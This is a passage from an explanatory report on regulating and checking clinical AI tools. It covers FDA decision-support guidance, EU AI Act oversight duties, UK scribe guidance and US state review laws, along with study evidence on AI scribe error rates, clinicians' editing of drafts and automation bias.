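FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the statutory criteria. FDA published this guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a revised version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, and the criteria have not changed.

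The main relaxation concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA considers a specific diagnosis or treatment to be a directive, so software that produces one fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion". The software is still legally a device, but FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements. It could reverse this policy without a change in the law. One of FDA's examples is a score that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A ten-year risk score for the patient on lisinopril would probably qualify too.

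National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. When several antibiotics are reasonable for an infection, a developer whose software names just one has a weaker claim to discretion. If the software ranks them all, it meets the third criterion outright, even though a busy doctor may choose the drug at the top. So the classification can depend more on how the software presents its advice than on how strongly it influences the doctor.

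The guidance also moves the test for time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. FDA reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's overall approach to such software remains the same. However, the move matters for software that gives a single recommendation, because enforcement discretion covers only software that meets every criterion except the third. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, so it is not covered even when it has only one sensible output.

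FDA has not defined "time-critical". It treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as failing the fourth criterion. But at a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Deoras said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. A developer of a hospital alert therefore has to estimate how much time a doctor would have to consider it, and may want FDA's opinion before relying on the exemption.

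This test reflects FDA's view that automation bias increases when people have little time. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. One article is weak support for a rule that affects so many products. But the objection does not show that hurried doctors check software well, and the statute requires an opportunity for independent review regardless of the evidence on automation bias.

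### Whether a doctor can review a language model's advice

Under the fourth criterion, the exemption applies only if a clinician can check the software's advice. FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating the intended users and patients, identifying the inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. Deoras said that software using a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations.

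The "basis" of a language model's advice could mean the published evidence that supports it or the process that produced it. A doctor can check the evidence if the software links to the relevant passage of a guideline, but cannot follow the process, because it consists of calculations with an enormous number of learned values. The model can write an explanation, but this is also generated text and may not match the calculations that led to the advice.

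One of FDA's examples suggests that the fourth criterion is demanding. It describes software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The software fails the criterion because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its advice. Many language-model products would have similar trouble meeting the criterion because their developers build on another company's model and know little about its training data. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises developers to consider whether the training data are accessible enough for a professional to complete an independent review.

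A model that answers from its training alone may also fail the second criterion. FDA expects medical information other than the patient's own to come from independently verified sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A model's training text usually includes a lot of material that nobody has independently verified.

The exemption is therefore realistic for software that answers a non-urgent question from a current guideline and shows how the patient's details match it. It is hard to justify for a model that gives an opinion without checkable sources. The legal test concerns what the software is intended to let users do, so a product can pass even if its users never open a source. FDA may ask for usability testing if it doubts that users can review the advice, but Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations for that testing. A hospital should not take a product's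 exempt status as evidence that its doctors check the advice.

### One product in three forms

Suppose a company sells software for treating infections. In the simplest version, a doctor enters the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and the software lists suitable drugs with the supporting guideline passages. This version would probably be exempt. If the software named a single drug and no other drug was appropriate, FDA would intend to exercise enforcement discretion. If it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail the first criterion and be a regulated device.

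The company then adapts the software to search hospital records for signs of sepsis and alert staff within minutes. The FDA lists a nearly identical function as a device. Faruq and Deoras say it fails the third and fourth criteria, because an alarm is a specific output that supports a time-critical decision. Using only ordinary medical information does not change this. A hospital buying such an alarm should ask for its FDA authorisation and check that the authorised use covers the wards where the hospital plans to install it.

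In the last form, the patient enters her own symptoms and the software tells her which antibiotic to request. This is also a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. FDA will not necessarily review it, since the agency leaves some low-risk patient software alone under separate policies. Covington notes that the January guidance still focuses only on tools for professionals. Advice about a specific prescription drug seems unlikely to count as low-risk, but general advice about fluids and rest might.

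Regulation lags the market most for patient-facing software. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer tools using generative AI were proliferating, although no medical device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. In August, FDA had published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes to assess risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper does not settle when such software is a medical device. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Comments are due by October 19, and formal guidance could be months or years away.

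### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes before they go on sale.

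The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, builds on this classification. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires assessment by a notified body. All three forms of the infection software would probably be high-risk, including the list of antibiotics that is exempt in the United States. Other clinical tools are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as triaging emergency patients or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A scribe that only documents a visit may fall outside both groups, but its developer's claims about what the notes are for could bring it under device law.

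Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

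Article 26 applies to deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if the system presents a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A nurse who monitors the renewal app but needs a manager's permission to stop it does not have the authority that Article 26 requires.

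Neither article requires a person to approve every output. A human on the loop could satisfy both, for example when an app issues low-risk renewals. The articles also set no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A hospital could formally comply by training its staff on automation bias without checking whether the training worked.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. An emergency triage system could belong to both groups, so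 a hospital that is unsure should plan for the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime.

The Act covers developers outside the EU that sell systems there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company therefore cannot rely on the FDA's exemption when it sells the same software to a hospital in Munich.

In December 2025 the European Commission went further than a delay and proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then have applied to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz, so medical devices remain fully within the AI Act.

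A separate part of the Commission's proposal could still have a similar effect by moving certain software into lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that this software would no longer need assessment by a notified body. Because the AI Act uses that assessment to decide which devices are high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to the reclassified software either, unless Annex III listed its use.

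### Scribes in the United Kingdom

In the UK, whether an AI scribe is a medical device depends largely on what it does with the transcript. According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI-enabled ambient scribing, software that only produces a transcript, which a qualified user can easily verify, is unlikely to be a medical device. Software that uses generative AI to process the transcript further, for example by summarising it, probably is one. A summary is harder to verify than a transcript because it can leave things out. Most scribes on sale draft a structured note, so they are probably medical devices.

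NHS England expects an AI scribe that summarises to have at least Class I registration with the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In Class I, the lowest risk class, the manufacturer generally declares that its own product meets the requirements, without independent assessment. Class I registration is therefore weak evidence that the notes are accurate. If the scribe also suggests diagnoses or treatments, it may belong in a higher class that requires independent assessment.

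Under the guidance, clinicians should also check and correct the output before anyone acts on it. The developer and the deploying organisation must each complete a clinical safety assessment, listing what could go wrong and how they will control it. The deployer also needs a data protection assessment. The device and data protection laws behind the guidance are binding, but the guidance itself is not legislation. The organisation is responsible for safe use under the guidance, but a practice whose doctors install a scribe on their own phones may have completed none of these steps.

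### Review and disclosure laws in US states

States regulate how clinicians and insurers use AI, including software that FDA exempts. California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic, hospital or doctor's office produces with generative AI. It doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. Each covered message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email and remain visible throughout an online chat. As enacted, section 1339.75 of the state's Health and Safety Code exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

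SB 1120, which took effect in California on the same day, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law does not require this review for approvals, so software can still speed them up. This fits the earlier point about unequal harms, since a wrong refusal usually hurts patients more than a wrong approval.

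Texas's SB 1188, in effect since September 1, 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they review all the records created with it to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients that they use AI, even if they review its output. Civil penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. As enacted, the provision concerns AI used "for diagnostic purposes", so it may not apply to an AI scribe that only documents the visit. A broader Texas law, HB 149, has required providers since January 2026 to disclose AI systems that they use in relation to a patient's care.

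| | AB 3030 (California) | SB 1120 (California) | SB 1188 (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | Health insurers | Health practitioners |
| Is human review compulsory? | No | Yes, before care is refused, delayed or changed | Yes, for records created with AI |
| Does review remove the duty to tell the patient? | Yes | Not applicable | No |

A state can also relax its own rules, as Utah has done for AI prescription renewals, but it cannot waive federal law.

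### How an exemption can reward a nominal review

AB 3030 gives clinics a reason to have someone review their messages, but little reason to make the review careful. If a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a week, checking each one for a minute takes clinicians almost 17 hours. Glancing at each for five seconds and clicking "approve" takes less than an hour and a half. The clinic would drop the disclaimer either way, and nobody outside it would know the difference unless someone investigated. The law sets no minimum review time and does not require the clinic to record what the clinician checked.

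Patients are worse off when a clinician clicks "approve" on software-written replies without checking them than when the replies are sent unreviewed with a disclaimer. A patient who knows that software wrote the advice might question a surprising instruction or call the clinic. Without the disclaimer, she may reasonably assume that the advice comes from her doctor.

There are reasons to have the exemption. A clinician who rewrites a draft and takes responsibility for it has arguably made the message their own, and patients may stop noticing disclaimers that appear on everything. If reviewed messages still needed a disclaimer, some clinics would also stop paying for review and send every message with one. But the law grants the same exemption for any review that a clinic can describe as reading.

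Compulsory review can be nominal too. In 2023, before SB 1120, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 goes further than AB 3030 by listing what the reviewer must consider, so an investigator can check the record against that list. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

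A clinic in California can avoid the problem by disclosing more than the law requires. It could include in every reply a phone number and a statement that AI drafted the message and a named clinician checked it. Because the disclosure would not depend on the quality of the review, the clinic would have no reason to exaggerate how much checking took place. It could also record how long each message was open and have a colleague recheck a sample.

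The table below lists the main things these rules require people to do. The rules change often, so a deployer should check the current official text before relying on any row.

| Tool | Jurisdiction | Required human act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support that lists options for a professional | United States | None in each case, but a professional must be able to review the basis of the advice if the software is to stay exempt | Exemption since December 2016; guidance of January 29, 2026 |
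| Sepsis alarm | United States | No general rule; follow the conditions of the device's authorisation | In force |
| App that advises patients on treatment | United States | No general federal duty to review each answer; device law may apply | In force; discussion paper of August 2026 |
| Emergency triage system listed in Annex III | European Union | Trained people with authority oversee it and can override or stop it | December 2, 2027 |
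| Medical device software that a notified body must assess | European Union | The same | August 2, 2028 |
| Scribe that summarises visits | England | A clinician checks and corrects the output before use | Guidance of April 2025 |
| AI-generated message about a patient's health | California | A licensed or certified provider reads and reviews it, or the message carries a disclaimer and contact details | January 1, 2025 |
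| Insurer's software for judging medical necessity | California | A licensed professional decides whether to deny, delay or modify care | January 1, 2025 |
| AI that recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Texas | The practitioner reviews the records created with AI and tells the patient about its use | September 1, 2025 |

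## Checking AI-drafted visit notes and summaries

Neither NHS England's guidance on AI scribes nor the Texas law on reviewing AI-generated records specifies how to check the drafts. To develop a workable method, a clinic needs to know how often drafts are wrong and which errors clinicians tend to miss.

### How often drafts are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an ambient scribe. They rated 356 of the drafts by answering four questions about errors. They also rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

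| Type of error | What the physician looked for | Drafts affected | Drafts with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the physician would have written but the draft left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | False information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | Something people did discuss, but wrongly recorded or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
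| Bias | Wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

About a third of the drafts had at least one error, and 19 of them (5.3 percent) had one rated 4 or 5. One of these drafts told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine. The ratings were subjective. A physician gave only a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's, although that error could seriously mislead a later prescriber.

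The physicians found these errors by comparing each draft with their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later. They did not use a transcript, so the count excludes anything the software left out and the physician had forgotten. The count may also be too high, because the question about omissions covered anything the physician would have written. That could include a swollen ankle that nobody mentioned aloud, which the scribe could not record. The physicians rated drafts, not signed notes, so the pilot does not show how many errors reached the record.

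Other researchers have compared notes with transcripts sentence by sentence. O'Kane and colleagues cite rates of 1.47 percent of note sentences for hallucinations and 3.45 percent of transcript sentences for omissions. At that per-sentence rate, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination if hallucinations occurred at random, roughly three times the rate in the Davis pilot. Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower this figure, and the Davis pilot used different software. Still, a method that doesn't depend on memory would be expected to find more errors.

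Both sources suggest that omissions are more common than hallucinations but less often dangerous. O'Kane and colleagues report that 44 percent of the hallucinated sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated 22 percent of the hallucinations and 11 percent of the omissions a 4 or 5.

### AI drafts compared with clinicians' notes

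Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes, so an error rate for AI drafts alone does not show whether AI scribes make records worse. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison by the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them.

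The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Background noise and face masks widened the gap.

The clinicians probably benefited from writing in a study instead of between patients, but they had only the recording, so they could not use anything they would have seen in a real visit. The raters scored overall quality and did not count errors, and a clear, well-organised note can still contain the wrong dose. O'Kane and colleagues found that quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety, and that AI notes in earlier studies had often scored well for organisation and thoroughness, the opposite of the result in the veterans' study. The results evidently depend on the product, the sound quality and whose notes the researchers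 use for comparison.

The comparison also leaves out the clinician's corrections. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted by The Hospitalist, said there was no current research on the edited note that enters the chart. Researchers at one Melbourne hospital have collected the material for such research. They kept the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note from each visit for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. A reviewer can compare all three to see which errors clinicians corrected and which they left in the notes they signed.

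### What two randomised trials found

The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of scribes in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5 percent relative to usual care. DAX reduced it by 1.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving on each AI-drafted note may have been larger.

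Measures related to burnout improved with both products. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, scores fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Lukac and colleagues say larger trials need to confirm these findings. Physicians in both groups reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. These reports cover only the errors that physicians noticed, so they don't measure how many entered the record unnoticed.

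Afshar and colleagues' trial involved 66 practitioners in two US states, who started using an AI scribe at randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the scribe lowered a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. The quality of their notes remained high, averaging between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on each measure.

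### Whether the time saved covers a careful check

For a clinician with 20 visits a day, 22 minutes is about 65 seconds a visit. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department study that also found a 65-second difference. Documentation took 2 minutes 45 seconds with an AI scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without one. Physicians there used the scribe mostly for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter, which may explain part of the saving. In another emergency department, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes when they used an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they used a human scribe.

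A careful check can take more than 65 seconds. A clinician who reads 200 words a minute needs two minutes just to read a 400-word note. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would be 90 minutes for 20 visits.

The 22 minutes saved already accounts for the checking that practitioners did during the trial, so those 90 minutes should not be subtracted from it. But the published results do not show how thorough that checking was. The saving is real if practitioners read every draft closely, but if they skimmed, some of it came from checks they skipped, and another 65 seconds of checking per note would use up the full 22 minutes.

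Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, says in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that reviewing drafts has taken up the time that scribes saved. She also warns that expectations of efficiency may leave clinicians with a heavier workload and less protected time for review. A clinic that books an extra patient into the 22 minutes makes this problem worse. A scribe that saves no time could still be worth having if it leaves clinicians less exhausted and lets them look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

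### What clinicians change and what they miss

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences. Of these, 40 percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medicines and 26 percent diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one group. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", or a hospital admission to an emergency department visit.

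Clinicians also made changes unrelated to accuracy, such as replacing "pain" with "myalgia" or turning long paragraphs into lists. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and every note in their sample contained edits. Their percentages therefore show where clinicians make changes, but not how often drafts are wrong.

The Davis pilot illustrates how little one can learn from the amount of editing. Ear, nose and throat physicians changed a median of 34 percent of the words in their drafts, yet gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Across specialties, the median was 9 percent, and clinicians left 15 percent of notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes may have been fine, since about two-thirds of rated drafts had no reported error. Small edits can also matter, since correcting a dangerous dose in a 400-word note may change only one word.

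A draft that omits a fact does not remind the clinician of it, and the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz points out in The Hospitalist that the rest of the note still reads coherently. A clinician who starts by reading the draft may also come to remember the visit as the draft describes it.

A template can help by listing what every note should cover. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed psychiatrists who had tried a scribe with actors playing patients. One said the draft showed that they had not asked about the patient's forensic history (any history of offending). But because a template contains only general headings, it could prompt a doctor to record current medicines and still not reveal that ibuprofen was missing from a list that already included lisinopril.

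Negative statements need particular care. In the same study, a psychiatrist asked whether the patient could hear voices, and the draft said the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist considered this a good translation into clinical language, but Bokhari and colleagues worry that such wording may imply an assessment that did not take place in that form, or at all. An incorrect negative statement is easy to overlook because it looks like the routine phrases in other notes. Speech recognition can also introduce one because, as Andrews notes, "do" and "don't" sound alike.

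### Messages and summaries for patients

AI also drafts replies to messages patients send through online portals. The clinician who checks a reply may not have seen the patient for months, and so may remember less about them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

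According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors. The physicians therefore caught only about 25 to 35 percent of the errors. Some must have edited a draft but left the mistake in, since more physicians missed the errors than sent the drafts unchanged. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

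The study was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious. But they might do worse in practice, where errors are probably rarer than four in 18 and clinicians have less reason to expect one. Automation bias is a likely cause, as it is in trials of diagnostic advice. Experience of errors does not seem to eliminate the problem. In Stoiacovici and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of regular users had come across a clinically relevant error, yet incomplete checking was still common.

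AI-drafted replies save little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, staff used only 19.4 percent of drafts. The software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered. If a clinician uses one draft in five and spends five seconds looking at each of the other four, that time cancels out the 20-second saving.

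Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting AI drafting software to each physician's way of communicating improved accuracy by 33 percent and reduced editing by 26 percent. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, still does not expect a portal to answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

Plain-language summaries pose a different problem because a good one has to include explanations that are not in the source, so a check that treats every addition as a hallucination would reject useful text. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) therefore checked patient details against the medical document and explanations against general medical knowledge. Seven oncologists at a German hospital reviewed 50 AI-drafted summaries of cancer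 treatment recommendations.

With instructions alone, the software made a critical error, one that could harm the patient, in 5 of 25 summaries. When the researchers added examples written by an expert, it made critical errors in 10 of 25, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. But the examples improved most of the automatic scores for readability and similarity to expert writing, so a developer who relied on those scores would have chosen the version with more critical errors.

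A clinic should generate the patient's summary from the signed note, not the first draft. Otherwise, the doctor may correct a dose in the record while the patient goes home with a summary that still lists the wrong one. The same applies to referral letters and any other document the AI scribe produces from the visit.

### A procedure for checking a note

Guo and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians a consistent routine that starts with high-risk details, instead of just telling them to review the draft. The steps below follow that advice and add a check for omissions. Nobody appears to have tested this exact sequence, so a clinic should try it on a small number of notes first.

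1. Before opening the draft, write down in a few words what the note has to contain. Include anything you saw or measured but did not say aloud.
2. Confirm that the draft is in the right patient's file. Then check every medicine, dose and allergy, using the medication list as well as your memory.
3. Read each negative statement, such as "no chest pain", and delete any that the visit does not support.
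4. Check the plan, including tests, referrals and follow-up dates. If a diagnosis was uncertain, make sure the note says so.
5. Compare the draft with the list from step 1 and add what is missing.
6. Use the recording to settle any remaining doubts. Also use it to check a new diagnosis or a changed dose, and to check more of the note if the visit was noisy or the software struggled with someone's speech.
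7. Sign the note. If there was no time to check it, leave it unsigned and marked as a draft.

The high-risk details come early so that a clinician who is interrupted has already checked them. For the patient on lisinopril, the steps could catch these errors:

| Error in the draft | Step most likely to catch it | What the recording would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril 20 mg, although she corrected herself to 10 mg | Medicines and doses | Both doses, and which one she gave last |
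| "No ankle swelling", which nobody discussed | Negative statements | No mention of ankles |
| No mention of the ibuprofen she takes | The clinician's list | Her statement that she takes it |
| No blood-pressure reading, because the doctor read it silently | The clinician's list | Nothing |
| Her husband's stroke recorded as hers | A recording check prompted by an unfamiliar diagnosis | Her husband's voice describing his own stroke |

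The same approach works for a reply to a patient's message. The clinician reads the message and the relevant part of the record, decides what the answer should be, and only then opens the draft.

Some patients' notes need more time to check than others. O'Kane and colleagues report higher transcription error rates for Black patients than for white patients, and for non-native English speakers than for native speakers. If a clinic allows the same few seconds for every note, these patients' signed records will tend to contain more errors.

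### Recordings, source links and the patient's check

Keeping the audio lets a clinician find out what someone actually said. A transcript is a weaker check because the draft may repeat any errors in it. A colleague who was not at the visit can also use the recording to look for omissions, which would be almost impossible from the note alone.

The main argument against keeping the recording is privacy. It contains everything people said, including remarks that don't belong in a medical record, and it could leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. They cite a study in which 81.6 percent of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3 percent after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would censor what they told the doctor, and checking the draft against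 the recording won't reveal what a patient left out, such as her drinking.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio until the clinician has signed the note and for a short period afterwards, then delete it automatically. The clinic should tell patients how long that period is. Deleting the audio as soon as the software produces a draft protects privacy best, but it makes step 6 impossible and limits what later audits can find.

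Scribe software can link each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript or audio that supports it. A clinician who doubts a lisinopril dose can then click on the sentence and hear the patient's words, without searching through a 15-minute recording. A sentence with no supporting passage is probably a hallucination. But the software can link to the wrong passage, and a clinician may take a link as proof without opening it.

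These links do not reveal omissions, because a sentence missing from the note has no link to click. To help doctors find omissions, the software would have to highlight parts of the conversation that it left out of the note. O'Kane and colleagues list automated flagging of likely omissions as a possible future development. The flagging would need to be selective, because most small talk doesn't belong in the note and a doctor who sees 40 highlighted passages will soon ignore them.

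The patient can check some facts better than anyone else. She knows which tablets she takes and that it was her husband who had the stroke. At the end of the visit, the clinician can ask her to confirm the medicines and the plan aloud, while misunderstandings are still easy to correct. If the clinician also reads out the blood pressure and other findings that would normally go unspoken, the scribe can record them.

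Sending the patient the finished note gives her more time to check it, but she may not read it, or may read it only after the pharmacy has dispensed the wrong dose. She also may not know that a finding is missing or what a medical term means. Her check usefully adds to the clinician's, but the clinic should not rely on it.

### How many omissions a clinician might sign

In the Davis pilot, 64 of 356 drafts (18 percent) omitted something. At that rate, a clinician with 20 visits a day would receive about 3.6 drafts with an omission. If they caught three out of four of these, they would sign about 0.9 incomplete notes a day, or between four and five in a working week.

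The result depends heavily on the share caught, and nobody has measured it for omissions in AI-drafted notes during ordinary practice. The table compares the assumed share of three in four with rates from two related tasks.

| Share of omissions caught | Basis | Incomplete notes signed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Physicians correcting errors in drafted messages, in Biro and colleagues' simulation | 2.5 |
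| 75% | Assumption | 0.9 |
| 88% | Human review of speech-recognition notes, cited by O'Kane and colleagues | 0.4 |

The last figure comes from a study in which review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Neither comparison is exact, because both studies counted errors other than omissions.

Most of the omitted details would do little harm. Physicians rated an omission 4 or 5 in 7 of the 356 drafts, so a clinician who caught three in four of these drafts would sign one about every ten working days. Across all types of error, 19 drafts had a potentially serious mistake, and the same clinician would sign one about every four working days.

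These estimates may be too low, because the pilot counted only the omissions that physicians noticed when asked to look for them. If a physician had forgotten that the patient mentioned ibuprofen, the pilot would not have counted its omission from the draft. A physician checking the draft from memory would miss the same omission, however carefully they read it, but could still find it by checking the recording or asking the patient.

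## Reviewing decision-support advice without deferring to it

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted note can compare it with what they remember of the visit. Advice on diagnosis or treatment is harder to check, because doctors often ask for it when they are unsure of the answer. Experiments with written cases have mostly found doctors following bad advice, but two large studies in Kenyan clinics found clinicians ignoring a lot of good advice.

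### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

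Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

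These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations. If physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was twice the average, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians reliably reject bad advice. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial did not include any. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians, also enrolled only people with AI training. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to receive it and others not.

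Teaching doctors to be sceptical may help only modestly. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that efforts aimed only at reducing bias have had inconsistent results. A doctor who does not know that an antibiotic is unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys may accept the software's recommendation to prescribe it, even if they distrust the software.

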